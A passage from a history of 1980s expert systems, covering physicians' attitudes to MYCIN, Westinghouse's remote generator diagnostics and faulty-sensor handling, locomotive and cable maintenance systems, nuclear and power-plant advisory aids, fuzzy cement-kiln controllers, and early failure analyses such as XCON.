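The group believed that explanations mattered to doctors but had no clinical trial to prove it, so it used a questionnaire. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on computers in medicine. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated local doctors who had not registered for it, and they made up 41% of the 149 whom the researchers had approached.

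The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation system on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42, followed by being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. The requirements that a system never make a wrong diagnosis and never make an error in planning treatment both scored below zero, at −0.45 and −0.25. The lowest score, −0.80, was for the requirement that a system's advice become the standard for acceptable medical practice.

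When asked about 17 possible effects of such systems, the physicians on average expected only three: more government control of medicine, higher costs, and patients blaming the computer for errors in their care. They rated serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice, as slightly more unlikely than likely, with an average score of 0.32 on a scale where +2 meant very unlikely. Their answers varied widely, so some did expect legal trouble, but the average does not suggest that fear of lawsuits dominated their view.

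The survey measured opinions about systems that most of the physicians had never used. They most firmly rejected the idea that computers would waste their time, yet MYCIN could have taken up an hour of it. The high score for explanations is also only a stated preference. PUFF entered routine use although the specialist read a finished report and did not question the program. A lung specialist could compare the report with the measurements, and perhaps needed an explanation less than a doctor choosing antibiotics outside their own field.

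The doctors were also not a cross-section of the profession. Almost all of them had links to a university hospital, and more than half had chosen to attend a course on the subject. Doctors in private practice, for whom the group had largely designed MYCIN, had less favourable expectations than academic doctors, averaging 0.22 compared with 0.55. The course taught its students more about computing but did not significantly change how they expected computers to affect medicine.

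Doctors' attitudes may have mattered more than the systems' builders implied when they emphasised practical obstacles. *Why doctors don't use computers*, a study of practising physicians, residents and medical students, found that attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital's computer system. These attitudes were somewhat independent of earlier experience with computers, so bad experiences do not fully explain them. But the system handled hospital information and was not an expert system, so the study is only indirect evidence of how doctors would have treated MYCIN.

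### The "Greek Oracle"

Randolph Miller, who had tested INTERNIST-I, came to think that the usual form of consultation was a mistake. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), he and his colleague Fred Masarie criticised programs that expected a doctor who could not solve a case to hand over the facts and wait passively for the answer, like a visitor to an ancient oracle. They objected that this wastes the doctor's knowledge. A doctor who has examined a patient always knows more about the case than they can type into a computer, and can often see at once that a suggestion is irrelevant. The program's advantage is that it can search a large store of facts about diseases without forgetting any. Miller and Masarie wanted the doctor to direct the work and use the program as a set of tools. With their own program, QMR, a doctor could look up the profile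 of one disease, or ask which diseases might explain a combination of findings, without submitting the whole case for a verdict.

MYCIN's builders had made a similar criticism of their own program in 1984. They wrote that it took the role of the expert and left doctors in the undesirable position of asking a machine for help. By then they were experimenting with a version of ONCOCIN that commented on a doctor's own plan. MYCIN did give users some influence over the treatment, but only after they had answered its questions. In the sample consultation, the user answered 43 questions, then rejected one of the recommended drugs, ampicillin, and received another combination along with a comparison of the two.

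PUFF is a problem for Miller and Masarie's argument because it was more like an oracle than MYCIN was. The specialist took no part in its reasoning and only received a report. PUFF succeeded because the report took almost no effort to get and a specialist could easily check it. A doctor's passivity therefore seems to have mattered less than how long an answer took to get and how hard it was to judge.

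Even a well-designed program may go unused if its advice adds little to what the doctor already knows. MYCIN's builders suspected that this was partly true at Stanford, where doctors needed less help with antibiotics than doctors elsewhere, or at least did not want it. MYCIN had only matched the university's specialists in the meningitis trial, so it had the most to offer where no specialist was available. But the builders had little daily contact with doctors outside the university, and those doctors did not have the computers to run it.

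The same objection applies to programs that gave doctors more control, because consulting QMR or a similar program brought only a small improvement in Friedman's study. A better interface could save doctors time on each consultation, but it would not make the advice more useful.

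## What changed when expert systems watched equipment for faults?

Expert systems could get data more easily about industrial machines than about patients, because sensors already measured the machines and nobody had to type in the facts of each case. The longest-lived example came from Westinghouse, an American company that made steam turbines and the electricity generators they drive. In 1981 one of its managers asked Mark Fox, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, whether a program could use the company's engineering expertise to predict a breakdown early enough for a power station to plan the repair. Fox wrote the first version of the Process Diagnosis System (PDS) and demonstrated it to Westinghouse in March 1982.

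An unplanned shutdown at a power station cost millions of dollars, according to *Early AI Diagnostics at Westinghouse* (Bellows, 2019), a memoir by the chemist who wrote many of the system's rules. Much of the cost was replacement electricity, which was usually cheaper at weekends, so a warning that let the station postpone a shutdown by a few days could save a lot of money. Even if the shutdown could not wait, a warning gave staff time to get parts and tools ready.

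Westinghouse had already tried to predict faults from conditional probabilities, the likelihood of a fault given certain readings. Its prototype handled only three inputs and three outputs, and specialists had to estimate the probabilities because there were too few faults to calculate them. Even a common fault might occur only several times a year across the whole fleet. Neural networks, which learn from examples, would also have had too few faults to learn from. But engineers who understood the machines could write rules about faults they had rarely seen.

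A power station's ordinary alarms went off when a reading passed a fixed limit. Tight limits would have burdened operators with constant alarms, so the alarms were set not to respond to small changes. PDS was meant to detect a developing fault before any one reading passed its limit, by combining small changes from many sensors.

### From the sensor to the operator's screen

The first commercial service used GenAID, a set of PDS rules for generators. Its main task was to find cracked strands in the stator, the stationary part of a generator, where the current is produced. Bellows recalls that the customer was running some generators at their design limit because a new unit was late.

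A large machine could have more than 1,000 sensors, each taking a reading about once a second. A computer at the power station recorded a reading only if it differed from the last recorded one by more than a set margin. It sent the data over a leased telephone line to Westinghouse's diagnostic centre in Orlando, Florida, about every 15 minutes, or within a minute of an alarm at the station.

In Orlando, PDS reasoned forward from the data but used certainty factors like MYCIN's to measure how strongly the evidence supported its conclusions. One rule might use a temperature reading from the stator to support an intermediate conclusion, such as that part of the winding was too hot. Other rules would combine that conclusion with evidence from other sensors to support the diagnosis of a particular malfunction. PDS could also store successive readings and calculate how fast they were changing.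 It used different rules for different operating states, because a pattern that signals trouble in steady running may be normal during startup.

The centre then sent the diagnosis and recommended actions back to the power station, where they appeared on a screen for the operator. About 98% of diagnoses arrived within two minutes of the station sending the data, which was fast enough for faults that develop over hours or days. For sudden failures, the station still relied on its own control system, which could sound an alarm or stop the machine without waiting for a diagnosis from Orlando.

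The centre opened as a commercial service in March 1985. It had engineers on duty day and night and monitored seven generators, all belonging to one customer. Robert Osborne, who managed the work at Westinghouse, wrote in *Online, Artificial Intelligence-Based Turbine Generator Diagnostics* (1986) that the program had been diagnosing seven large generators since July 1984. The earlier date probably marks the start of field trials.

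### When the sensor is the broken part

The project's most important safety finding was that the sensors failed more often than the machines they measured. Unplanned shutdowns took up less than 1% of a generator's time, while sensors drifted, wore out or produced random errors. A strange reading could easily come from a faulty sensor on a working generator. If the program treated every reading as correct, it could lead a station to shut down a generator that had nothing wrong with it.

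A broken sensor could also hide a fault. Bellows gives the example of a sensor that measures sodium in the water and steam of a power station, where impurities can damage the equipment. If the sensor got stuck at one part per billion, a normal reading, an alarm triggered only by high readings would never go off, however much sodium entered the water.

PDS therefore diagnosed its sensors before it diagnosed the machine. It compared a sodium sensor with other sodium sensors and with different instruments testing the same water sample. If the sensor reported high sodium, PDS first recorded an unconfirmed conclusion that sodium was high. A rule then passed the strength of this conclusion to a second, validated conclusion, which the rules about equipment faults could use. PDS normally passed on the full strength, but it passed on less if the sensor appeared faulty.

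PDS also had to keep diagnosing the machine without the faulty sensor. Suppose a rule about a cooling fault relies on three sensors. Two of them support the diagnosis at 0.9 and 0.8, while the third has failed, so PDS sets its support to 0. The result depends on how the rule combines the three numbers:

- An AND rule takes the lowest number, so the result is 0.
- An equal average gives (0.9 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.57.
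- If the failed sensor's weight is removed, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.85.

With the AND rule, one broken instrument cancels the evidence from two working ones. The equal average is better, but it still counts a missing measurement as zero, which lowers the result. PDS avoided both problems with what its developers called parametric alteration rules, which changed the weights in other rules after the sensor checks. Westinghouse patented the method, which Kemper, Lowenfeld and Fox (1987) describe in *Rule based diagnostic system with dynamic alteration capability*.

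The same method could still use a sensor that was wearing out by giving it less weight. If the first two sensors gave support of 0.9 and 0.8 and the third was drifting and gave 0.3, the equally weighted average would be about 0.67. Halving the third sensor's weight would raise the result to (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.15) ÷ 2.5 = 0.74.

After reweighting, the 0.85 is based on two sensors, and the operator cannot tell that from the number alone. Reweighting also depends on correctly identifying the faulty sensor. If two sensors have the same defect and the third is correct, comparing them may lead the program to discard the only good reading.

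Checking sensors also took many rules. *Diagnostic tolerance for missing sensor data* argued that programs which link symptoms directly to faults run into too many combinations when isolating faulty sensors. Ten sensors, each working or broken, have 1,024 possible combinations of states. PDS could adjust the weights in one rule instead of needing a separate rule for each combination. Its developers also wrote general blocks of rules that could check any sensor, as Kemper and Kleinosky explained in *Diagnostic apparatus*, another Westinghouse patent.

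These methods reduced the work, but developers still had to adapt the rules to real instruments. When Westinghouse first installed ChemAID, its set of rules for water and steam chemistry, at a customer's power station, the sensors were less precise than the developers had assumed. They had to change the rules substantially, although they had already started the whole system again from scratch several times.

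### How judgement moved to the manufacturer

Before the service, someone at the power station had to notice that a generator was behaving oddly and decide whether to ask for help. With the service, an engineer in Orlando might notice first and telephone the station. When they wrote the rules, Westinghouse's specialists had also decided which small changes mattered and what the operator should do about them.

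GenAID monitored generators and issued warnings and recommendations, but it did not control the machines. Operators could follow, question or ignore a recommendation, and the station still decided whether to stop a generator. GenAID also took little diagnostic work away from operators because, as Bellows says, an operator might know that something was wrong but usually could not diagnose it.

Westinghouse ran the rules at a centre in Orlando partly because the control computers at power stations could not run them. Running them centrally also let specialists correct a rule quickly and apply a lesson from one station to all similar ones. But a mistaken rule could spread just as widely, and the arrangement made customers more dependent on the manufacturer. In 1986 Westinghouse introduced a patented way of monitoring stator temperatures that was initially available only to the centre's customers.

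Besides watching the screen, the engineers on duty wrote and revised rules, looked after the customers assigned to them and spoke to plant operators every day. The company's other specialists were on call, and those who wrote the rules could connect to the central computer from home. Engineers and operators could telephone each other with questions. Operators seem to have valued this most at night, when they knew that someone who understood generators was already awake.

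In these conversations, operators could supply facts that the sensors could not. For example, a technician might have just disconnected an instrument, which could explain a reading that the program had taken for a fault. The engineer could explain why a diagnosis had appeared and how seriously to take it. A doctor using MYCIN would have had only the program to question. Operators may have trusted the Westinghouse service partly because they trusted the people on the telephone, so its success does not show that they would have trusted the program alone.

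Later versions gave operators more of the evidence. Gray and King (1991), in *User interface graphically improves generator AI diagnostics*, described a new display at a large nuclear power station in the American Midwest that had used GenAID since 1988. The display showed the main measurements behind a diagnosis and marked the suspect component on a diagram. Gray and King, who worked for Westinghouse, wrote that the display helped operators understand a diagnosis and made them more confident in it. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the diagnosis is right or the display also helps operators recognise when it is wrong.

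### How good were the diagnoses?

Almost everything known about the service comes from people who built or ran it, and the fullest history relies mainly on their memories. Osborne wrote that the program had correctly diagnosed "a significant number" of problems with generators and instruments. Gonzalez, Osborne and colleagues (1986) claimed in *On-Line Diagnosis of Turbine-Generators using Artificial Intelligence* that a diagnostic system identified problems earlier and more accurately than simple alarm limits. To judge these claims, readers would also need to know how many faults the program missed and how often it gave false warnings. Independent evaluations and customers' accounts are hard to find.

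Even a careful trial on seven generators would have taken a long time. If each generator had a serious fault once every 20 years, the group would have about one every three years. A few years without a breakdown would therefore be weak evidence that the program worked. Inspections could provide better evidence, since engineers who opened a generator after a warning could see whether a strand had cracked. But they would also have had to inspect generators that the program had not flagged to find out what it had missed.

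The builders report that after a few years, managers from one power station travelled to Orlando to ask whether the service was worth its price, because it had found no major generator fault at their station. The centre's staff pointed to energy savings instead. The generators ran in hydrogen, and purer hydrogen caused less drag on the moving parts. According to the staff, raising the hydrogen's purity by 1% would save enough energy to pay for the service, and their dozens of recommendations about regulators and gas flow had raised it by at least that much.

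The customer ordered the service again, which is some evidence that it was useful, although the seller had made the calculation. The calculation concerned efficiency, so it did not show that the service prevented breakdowns, which was why Westinghouse had built it.

### Locomotives and telephone cables

Other large American companies built fault-finding systems at about the same time, but arranged the work differently. General Electric tried to put a specialist's knowledge on a computer beside the machine, rather than send data from the machine to specialists as Westinghouse did. General Electric's system, DELTA (later called CATS-1), helped mechanics repair diesel-electric locomotives in railway workshops.

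*DELTA: An Expert System for Diesel Electric Locomotive Repair* (Bonissone and Johnson, 1983) described a prototype with about 530 rules, which covered part of one senior field engineer's knowledge. A mechanic first entered details of the locomotive and the symptoms its crew reported. DELTA listed possible faults and mostly worked backward from each one to look for evidence. The mechanic answered questions on the screen with a single key and carried out the tests DELTA specified, and DELTA then recommended a repair. About 200 of the rules served a help system, which could show where a part was or play a repair sequence from a video disc.

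DELTA was meant to replace the trial and error of inexperienced mechanics, which wasted time in the workshop. The mechanics still took the measurements and did the repairs, but the program determined much of the order in which they worked. Experienced mechanics could ask why the program needed a fact, and beginners could ask how to find it.

General Electric's research laboratory delivered the first prototype of CATS-1 to the company's locomotive business in July 1983. Bonissone and Johnson called the early results promising, but six months of field tests still lay ahead. *Artificial Intelligence Research at General Electric* (Sweet, 1985) reported that field tests had validated the system and that two railway companies had received prototypes. Sweet, who managed the company's work on such systems, gave no repair times or error rates. CATS-1 did not make specialists unnecessary, since highly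 skilled General Electric engineers were still diagnosing locomotives from their fault logs in the late 1990s.

The telephone company AT&T built ACE (Automated Cable Expertise) to find cables that needed preventive maintenance. ACE took its data from CRAS, an existing database of customers' complaints and completed repairs, so its users, the maintenance managers and staff who received its reports, did not have to consult it. Trained analysts already searched this database for signs of recurring trouble, but there were too few of them to read everything in time.

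Waldes, Lustgarten and Stolfo (1985), in *Are Maintenance Expert Systems Practical Now?*, explained how ACE took over part of that search. Each customer's line used a pair of wires, and a cable contained many pairs. One of ACE's roughly 200 rules said, in paraphrase:

> If a range of pairs in a cable has produced many complaints, and most of the repairs to them took place in the terminal block, then look for an address that those repairs have in common.

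When many complaints shared an address, one damaged connection box might be causing them all. ACE could retrieve more records from the database to check, then assess whether preventive work would reduce future trouble, what kind of work was needed and where. It emailed its conclusions to the people responsible. A mistaken recommendation might waste a repair crew's time, but a manager could reject it and did not have to decide in an emergency.

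*The ACE (Automated Cable Expert) Experiment* (Miller, Copp and colleagues, 1983) discussed the methods used in a formal field evaluation of ACE. By 1985 AT&T was selling the system. Waldes and colleagues took such systems as proof that the technology was ready and predicted rapid growth. But they gave no figures comparing ACE's recommendations with those of human analysts, and no figures for cable failures before and after ACE was introduced. They also had a stake in the technology, because Stolfo had helped to design ACE and the other two worked for a computer company.

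They wrote that expert systems could pass the knowledge of the best and most expensive specialists to less expert repair staff. They thought airlines could use the systems to reorganise maintenance, which was then done mostly by highly paid union mechanics. They also said that CATS-1 shortened the training of new mechanics, but gave no measurements. These were reasons for employers to buy such systems, but there was still no evidence that cheaper staff could do the work equally well.

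### What became of the Westinghouse system

By the end of the 1980s, Westinghouse was combining separate sets of rules for generators, turbines and steam chemistry. Together they contained more than 10,000 rules and used data from hundreds of sensors. Bellows counts 13 people in the development group at its peak in about 1989, not including specialists elsewhere in the company who contributed rules.

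Westinghouse then stopped developing the system for financial reasons. Deregulation had made electricity companies uncertain about their future, so they cut costs and postponed major maintenance. In the mid-1990s Westinghouse phased out its contracts for remote diagnosis. Customers asked for a version they could run at their own power stations without a yearly fee, and Westinghouse rewrote PDS for personal computers. It delivered 13 of these systems in the late 1990s and early 2000s, returning part of the work to the stations.

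GenAID survived this period but ChemAID did not. According to Bellows, this was because GenAID helped operators with a problem they usually could not solve, while the chemists who used ChemAID could generally diagnose chemical problems themselves. His explanation fits what happened with MYCIN at Stanford, where doctors did not much want help with antibiotics.

The German company Siemens acquired the business in 1998, as power companies were buying many more gas turbines. These turbines ran hot enough to melt parts that lacked special protection, and the manufacturer began to include remote monitoring in long-term service contracts. By 2015 the successor to PDS was monitoring more than 1,200 turbines and generators, again from a central service. Its developers had rewritten the rule-processing program at least five times and added statistical models that estimated what each sensor should read,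 so the rules could use the difference between expected and actual values.

By then the system could produce more than 16,000 different outputs, 60% of which concerned faults in sensors rather than in the machines or their operation. Engineers still had to adjust the rules for each newly connected machine to reduce false warnings and missed faults. Siemens continued to employ engineers to monitor the results, but its staff said that without the program the service would have needed many more engineers and been too expensive.

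## How much control did power and process plants give to expert systems?

GenAID, Westinghouse's program for generators, looked for faults that took hours or days to develop. Developers thought expert systems could also help control-room operators, who might have only minutes in an emergency to work out what had gone wrong and respond. But nearly all the systems they built for control rooms only gave advice, and many never got beyond a prototype or trial. Cement works gave programs more control by letting them adjust kilns directly.

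| System | Task | Most it could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAID | Diagnosing faults in generators | Recommend an action | In service from 1985 |
| FALCON | Diagnosing faults in a chemical reactor | Watch and warn | Installed by the end of 1987 |
| APEX | Detecting blocked coal at a power station | Watch and warn | Trial with operators in 1987 |
| EXTRA | Diagnosing electrical failures at a nuclear station | Recommend a procedure | Due in service in early 1989 |
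| TEX-I | Diagnosing faults in a nuclear reactor's cooling system | Recommend an action | Prototype connected to a simulator |
| RFME | Choosing a way to cool a reactor after an emergency shutdown | Recommend an action | Prototype on a personal computer |
| TOAST | Locating faults on an electricity network | Answer when consulted | Research program |
| Fuzzy kiln controllers | Adjusting fuel and air in cement kilns | Act directly | In commercial use from about 1980 |

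### The nuclear industry's position

In October 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought specialists together in Vienna to discuss expert systems. The IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), which contains their joint report and papers, lists about 40 systems, including one that diagnosed turbine vibration and one that planned how to refuel a reactor. Most countries active in the field were still building prototypes. The systems in use were mostly sets of rules on personal computers, while the more sophisticated ones were still in development.

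The specialists ruled out any system that would fully replace people or rank above them. For the immediate future, they wanted systems based on a plant's risk studies to advise operators, not control the plant. They did not expect expert systems to change the established methods of keeping reactors safe.

Three officials from Argentina's nuclear energy commission, Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst, wanted to keep the operator in charge. They argued that an accident might develop in a way nobody had foreseen, and that an operator could respond with creativity and common sense, which programs had had little success in imitating. They also thought neither operators nor the public would accept a program that bypassed the operator.

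### Hundreds of alarms at once

Sorting alarms was the most obvious job for an expert system in a control room. At unit 2 of Bugey, a French nuclear power station, EXTRA had to process about 2,000 alarm lights, 5,024 on/off signals and 1,550 measurements. G. Govindarajan, who described plans for India's reactors at the Vienna meeting, wrote that a disturbance might produce several hundred messages a minute and that the important one might get lost among them.

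Many alarms arrive together because one failure causes others. If the circuit breaker that supplies a pump opens, the pump stops and the pressure at its outlet falls. The operator needs to know about the breaker, but the low pressure sets off an alarm of its own, and so may every piece of equipment that depends on the pump. The IAEA specialists used this case to explain alarm filtering. In paraphrase, the rule is:

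> If the breaker that supplies the pump is open, do not display the alarm for low pressure at the pump's outlet.

A program could also rank the remaining alarms by urgency, or go further and diagnose the failure behind them.

The pump rule is safe only if the open breaker is the only cause of the low pressure. Suppose a pipe has also burst. The rule hides the low-pressure alarm, so the operator closes the breaker and restarts the pump, which pushes more water out of the burst pipe. The alarm reappears once the breaker is closed, but by then the plant has lost time and perhaps cooling water. A faulty breaker sensor could do more harm, because if it shows a closed breaker as open, the rule will hide the alarm for as long as the fault lasts. A more cautious rule would move the alarm to a secondary list and bring it back if the pressure fell further than a stopped pump could explain.

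The specialists saw this danger. They scored possible uses of expert systems from 0 to 4 on several scales. Alarm filtering got 4 for the availability of the necessary knowledge, software and hardware, but 0 for tolerance of errors. Overall, it scored 19 out of 24 for achievability and 10 for benefits. Diagnosing the event behind the alarms scored 15 for benefits but only 8 for achievability. These scores were a group's opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that the industry was cautious because the aids that would help operators most were also the hardest to build reliably.

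Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board had already tried to reduce alarms and display their main cause at several power stations. J. Jenkinson of the Board reported that these schemes had not been totally successful and that operating staff had simplified them over the years. Govindarajan was more positive, citing experience elsewhere that ranking alarms and presenting them in layers had dealt with the problem satisfactorily. Neither gave figures for how often a scheme had hidden an important alarm.

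### From filtering to diagnosis

EXTRA, which the French electricity company EDF developed for Bugey, did more than apply fixed filters. It first worked out the state of every electrical component from the plant's signals and a stored description of how the equipment was connected. If two signals contradicted each other, an instrument had probably failed. The program then listed the failures that could have caused the recorded events, and removed any that did not fit the state of the plant or were only consequences of another failure. Within 15 seconds of the first alarm, the operator saw the remaining failures, sometimes with the name of a procedure to follow, and could ask for the reasoning.

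This method was less likely than the pump rule to accept a false breaker signal, because it compared each signal with the others. But EXTRA covered only electrical failures, so it could not have diagnosed the burst pipe. EDF demonstrated a large prototype on a training simulator in 1986 and planned to have the system operating at Bugey by early 1989.

The Generating Board and its partners tested APEX at Thorpe Marsh, a coal-fired power station near Doncaster. Wet coal sometimes stuck in the bunkers above the mills that crushed it. The mill then contained too much air for the amount of dust, and the mixture could explode. Operators could prevent an explosion by filling the mill with inert gas, but this disturbed the furnace, so they were reluctant to do it without good reason. The existing instruments could not reliably detect the blockage.

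From July 1987, night-shift operators read APEX's messages and answered each one with "Agree", "Disagree" or "Can't say". The developers studied the answers the next day and improved the rules. The operators could judge the program before anyone relied on it, although their agreement did not prove that a message was correct. The partners kept the detailed results confidential, but Jenkinson reported that the available tools could not yet process a large generating unit's data fast enough, and that they could not be used in critical or safety-related roles because of questions about software quality.

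Govindarajan proposed an even stricter trial, in which an adviser would first run on live data with its display in the shift supervisor's room. It could move to the control room only when its chance of a wrong diagnosis was several orders of magnitude lower than an average operator's. Live operation alone could hardly show this. If operators misdiagnosed one disturbance in 100, the program would have to be wrong less than once in 10,000, and no plant has enough disturbances to test that.

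Even a modest advisory system like FALCON took a lot of work to build. The University of Delaware and the companies DuPont and Foxboro developed it for a reactor that made adipic acid, an industrial chemical. The reactor had only 30 process variables, but the project took about 12 person-years. The team wrote around 650 rules and built a simulation of the plant to test them. FALCON listed possible faults in order of likelihood, and operators could ask why it had suggested one. Z. Boger of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, who described the project in Vienna, concluded that a full system for a nuclear plant would be slow and expensive to develop.

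### Advice after a reactor shuts down

A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so operators have to keep cooling the core. RFME, a prototype that Reeves, Humphreys and colleagues presented in Vienna, was meant to diagnose an emergency, recommend a way to remove the heat and assess whether that method was working. It chose the method using a response tree, a diagram of all the routes by which water can reach the core.

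W. R. Nelson had developed response trees for LOFT, an American test reactor. One of LOFT's emergency cooling systems had four sources of water, two pumps and three places where water could enter the reactor. Different pipe connections between them allowed 144 possible routes. Some sources had cleaner water, and some entry points cooled the core better. One connection required someone to leave the control room and open valves in the basement of the reactor building. Nelson's group discussed these differences with LOFT's operators and numbered the routes in order of preference.

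In an emergency, the program removes every route that contains a failed component and selects the best one left. In an example from a later study by Nelson and Blackman, the main water tank, one pump and one entry point have failed, and the tree selects route 24B. It can also supply a procedure for opening that route. RFME displayed its choice on a diagram with the faulty components marked.

A response tree saves the operator from comparing dozens of routes under pressure, but it depends on a correct list of failed components. If a failed pump is missing from the list, the program may recommend a route that delivers no water. RFME did not yet receive data directly from a plant, so someone had to enter the readings, which would have taken time in an emergency. Its developers thought it could also help train operators. The IAEA specialists called accident management the most challenging use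 of expert systems in nuclear safety.

### Locating a fault on an electricity network

Electricity networks already had automatic protection. A relay detects a fault, such as a short circuit on a power line, and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. This happens too quickly for a person to take part. After the line was disconnected, the expert systems used the record of which relays and breakers had operated to find the fault, so that operators could restore the supply safely.

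In a hypothetical network, three power lines connect substation B to substations A, C and D. Each line has a relay and a breaker at each end. If lightning damages the line between A and B, the relays at both ends operate and both breakers open, so the damage is easy to locate.

If the breaker at B's end of the damaged line fails to open, current keeps reaching the fault through C and D, so back-up relays there open the breakers at their ends of the other two lines. Substation B then loses its supply, and the operator sees open breakers on three lines although only one is damaged.

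TOAST, an American program, could deal with such cases in three steps. Wong (1990), in *Applications of artificial intelligence and expert systems in power engineering*, described how they fitted together:

1. A diagnostic program with about 150 rules compared the state of the relays and breakers before and after the disturbance. It then listed possible causes in order of likelihood.
2. A simulator with about 250 rules predicted what would happen if a suggested cause were correct. It included back-up protection and equipment that failed to operate properly, and followed events in steps of one-sixtieth of a second.
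3. A third program compared the predicted final state of the network with the actual one.

In the example, the diagnostic program might suggest a damaged line between A and B and a stuck breaker. The simulator would predict open breakers at A, C and D, which is what the operator sees. But a fault inside substation B would have the same effect if the substation's own protection had failed. The relay at B's end of the line can distinguish between the two faults, because it should operate for a fault on the line but not for one in the substation behind it.

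If that relay's signal is lost, both explanations fit the breaker positions. The program can rank them, but it cannot determine which is right without other evidence, such as the exact time each breaker opened. If the fault is in the substation and the operator mistakenly reconnects B to C, current will flow into the fault again.

Fukui and Kawakami's program first tried rules for a single fault, then rules for several faults if those failed. If these led to a contradiction, it tried rules for unusual patterns and for missing information from relays that had not operated. Komai and Sakaguchi pointed out that any such set of rules may have gaps or contradict itself. Their program switched to a general problem-solving method when its rules failed. Wong gave the size or speed of several of these programs, but not how often they located a fault correctly.

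Programs for recovering from failures were also advisory. Kojima and colleagues built a prototype that planned how to restore power after a blackout. Operators could change the plan and, after a simulation had checked it, order the switching themselves. By 1990 the developers were testing the prototype on a real power system.

### Direct control of cement kilns

A cement kiln is a long, slowly turning steel tube in which burning fuel heats limestone and clay. It is difficult to control with a single equation because the materials vary and the conditions inside are hard to measure. Experienced operators instead used rules of thumb, such as adding a little fuel when the hottest part of the kiln was slightly cool. In the late 1970s the Danish company F. L. Smidth tried a program that used such rules to control a kiln directly, and it soon began selling such controllers.

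The controllers used fuzzy logic, which allows a statement such as "the kiln is slightly cool" to be partly true. Suppose a temperature counts as "slightly cool" to a degree of 0.7 and "normal" to a degree of 0.3. One rule increases the fuel by 2% if the kiln is slightly cool, and another leaves it unchanged if the temperature is normal. The controller can combine them like this:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0% = 1.4%

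The fuel therefore increases smoothly as the kiln cools, without a sudden jump when the temperature passes a fixed limit.

Direct control of a kiln was tolerable largely because mistakes took effect slowly. Material could take an hour or more to pass through, so a wrong adjustment did not usually cause immediate harm. The controller could correct it after later readings, or an operator could notice and take over.

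Limits on the program's output also reduced the harm from mistakes. If the program can change the fuel by no more than 2% at a time, one wrong conclusion cannot cut off the flame. But ten wrong increases in a row would raise the fuel by about 22%, so a kiln also needs a limit on the total change. If the program failed, ordinary controllers could hold the fuel and air at their existing settings while an operator took charge, and separate safety devices could still stop the burner. The plant therefore did not depend on the rules always being right, though a mistake might still waste fuel, spoil cement or damage the kiln's lining.

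The coal mills at Thorpe Marsh were less suitable for automatic control. If a blockage was suspected, a program would have had to choose between disturbing the furnace and risking an explosion. It could not add 2% more inert gas and wait an hour. The nuclear specialists in Vienna knew of small rule-based controllers that could change settings or carry out start-up and shutdown procedures, but described them as prototypes. They thought such controllers were worth investigating for nuclear plants.

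### Were some emergencies too fast for people?

The case for giving programs more authority was that people might take too long to decide. Kezunovic, Watson and colleagues (1991), in *Expert System Applications to Protection, Substation Control and Related Monitoring Functions*, gave the example of a transmission network that breaks up over tens of seconds or minutes. They thought an expert system could work out how to save the network in that time, while a person might struggle to. If an operator then had to study and approve the program's answer, the network might be lost anyway.

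The usual reply was that conventional protection already handled the fastest emergencies. Relays on power lines have to respond within milliseconds, and Kezunovic and colleagues thought expert systems were unlikely to be that fast. Grandi and colleagues opposed letting a program bypass the operator, except in safety systems that have to act immediately after an accident begins. They said the approach at Argentina's Embalse nuclear station was to stop the reactor first and look for the cause later. Stopping a reactor does not require diagnosing the accident, so a system that only does this can use much simpler logic than an expert system.

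The developers of TEX-I accepted this division of labour. They built it for SNR-300, a German reactor cooled by liquid sodium, whose protection system could shut it down within a fraction of a second. TEX-I would concentrate on slower changes, which gave the operator a fair chance to act before a shutdown. For example, it monitored the temperature of a pump that returned sodium to the reactor vessel. If the temperature was rather high and still rising, the program looked for a cause, such as a fault in the pump's cooling. If the pump became too hot, the plant's ordinary controls switched to a reserve pump, and TEX-I warned the operator if the switch failed. TEX-I did all this only on simulated data, and SNR-300 never went into operation.

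Conventional protection works less well for an electricity network than for a reactor. An automatic shutdown usually puts a reactor in a safer state and gives operators more time, although they still have to cool the core. Disconnecting a large part of a network causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. A network emergency that lasts tens of seconds may therefore require a careful choice about what to disconnect, and a person has little time to make it.

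Engineers could make part of that choice in advance. When a section of a network has too little generation, its frequency falls, and an automatic scheme disconnects groups of customers in stages until supply and demand balance. Wong described a program that he and Tsang had developed to choose the customers in each group. It used their priorities and gave circuits of equal priority an equal chance of selection. Engineers could check its choices before any emergency, and the automatic scheme did not have to wait for an expert system's output.

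But a plan made in advance may not suit the state of the network on the day. Kezunovic and colleagues noted that conventional relays had trouble adapting to changes in operating conditions. They suggested putting an expert system inside a relay to assess less obvious problems, which allowed more time for a response. The expert system could act without waiting for an operator, but it would hand control to a fast conventional program if a fault was severe.

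## How did expert systems fail, and could the failures be found in advance?

In 1989 a working party of the Council for Science and Society, a British charity that studied the social effects of new technology, published a short book called *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*. It identified five ways in which an expert system could fail. The computer journalist Tebbutt (1989), in *Expert systems present a moral maze*, summarised them roughly like this:

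- The information in the system is wrong.
- The rules are unreliable.
- The user understands a term differently from the way the system uses it.
- The program goes wrong when it receives an unexpected input.
- The people affected by the conclusions do not share the values behind them.

These failures need different tests. An engineer can find a wrong fact about a machine by checking the manual, but no manual can show that patients would object to a program's priorities.

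### Wrong information

The mistakes of XCON, a program that worked out which components a computer order required, are unusually well documented. XCON began as R1, a research program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer manufacturer Digital. R1 checked each order for a VAX computer, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. It needed eight to ten facts about each of 420 components. According to McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, Digital had no single source for all these facts, and collecting them took about three months of one person's work.

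From May to December 1980, staff at Digital's assembly plants sent in problem reports on about 40% of the orders R1 processed. An engineer sorted the reports by cause into five groups of about equal size: a wrong component description, an incorrect rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the order as entered, and confusion by the person reporting. Wrong descriptions therefore caused about one report in five, even though the components were Digital's own products.

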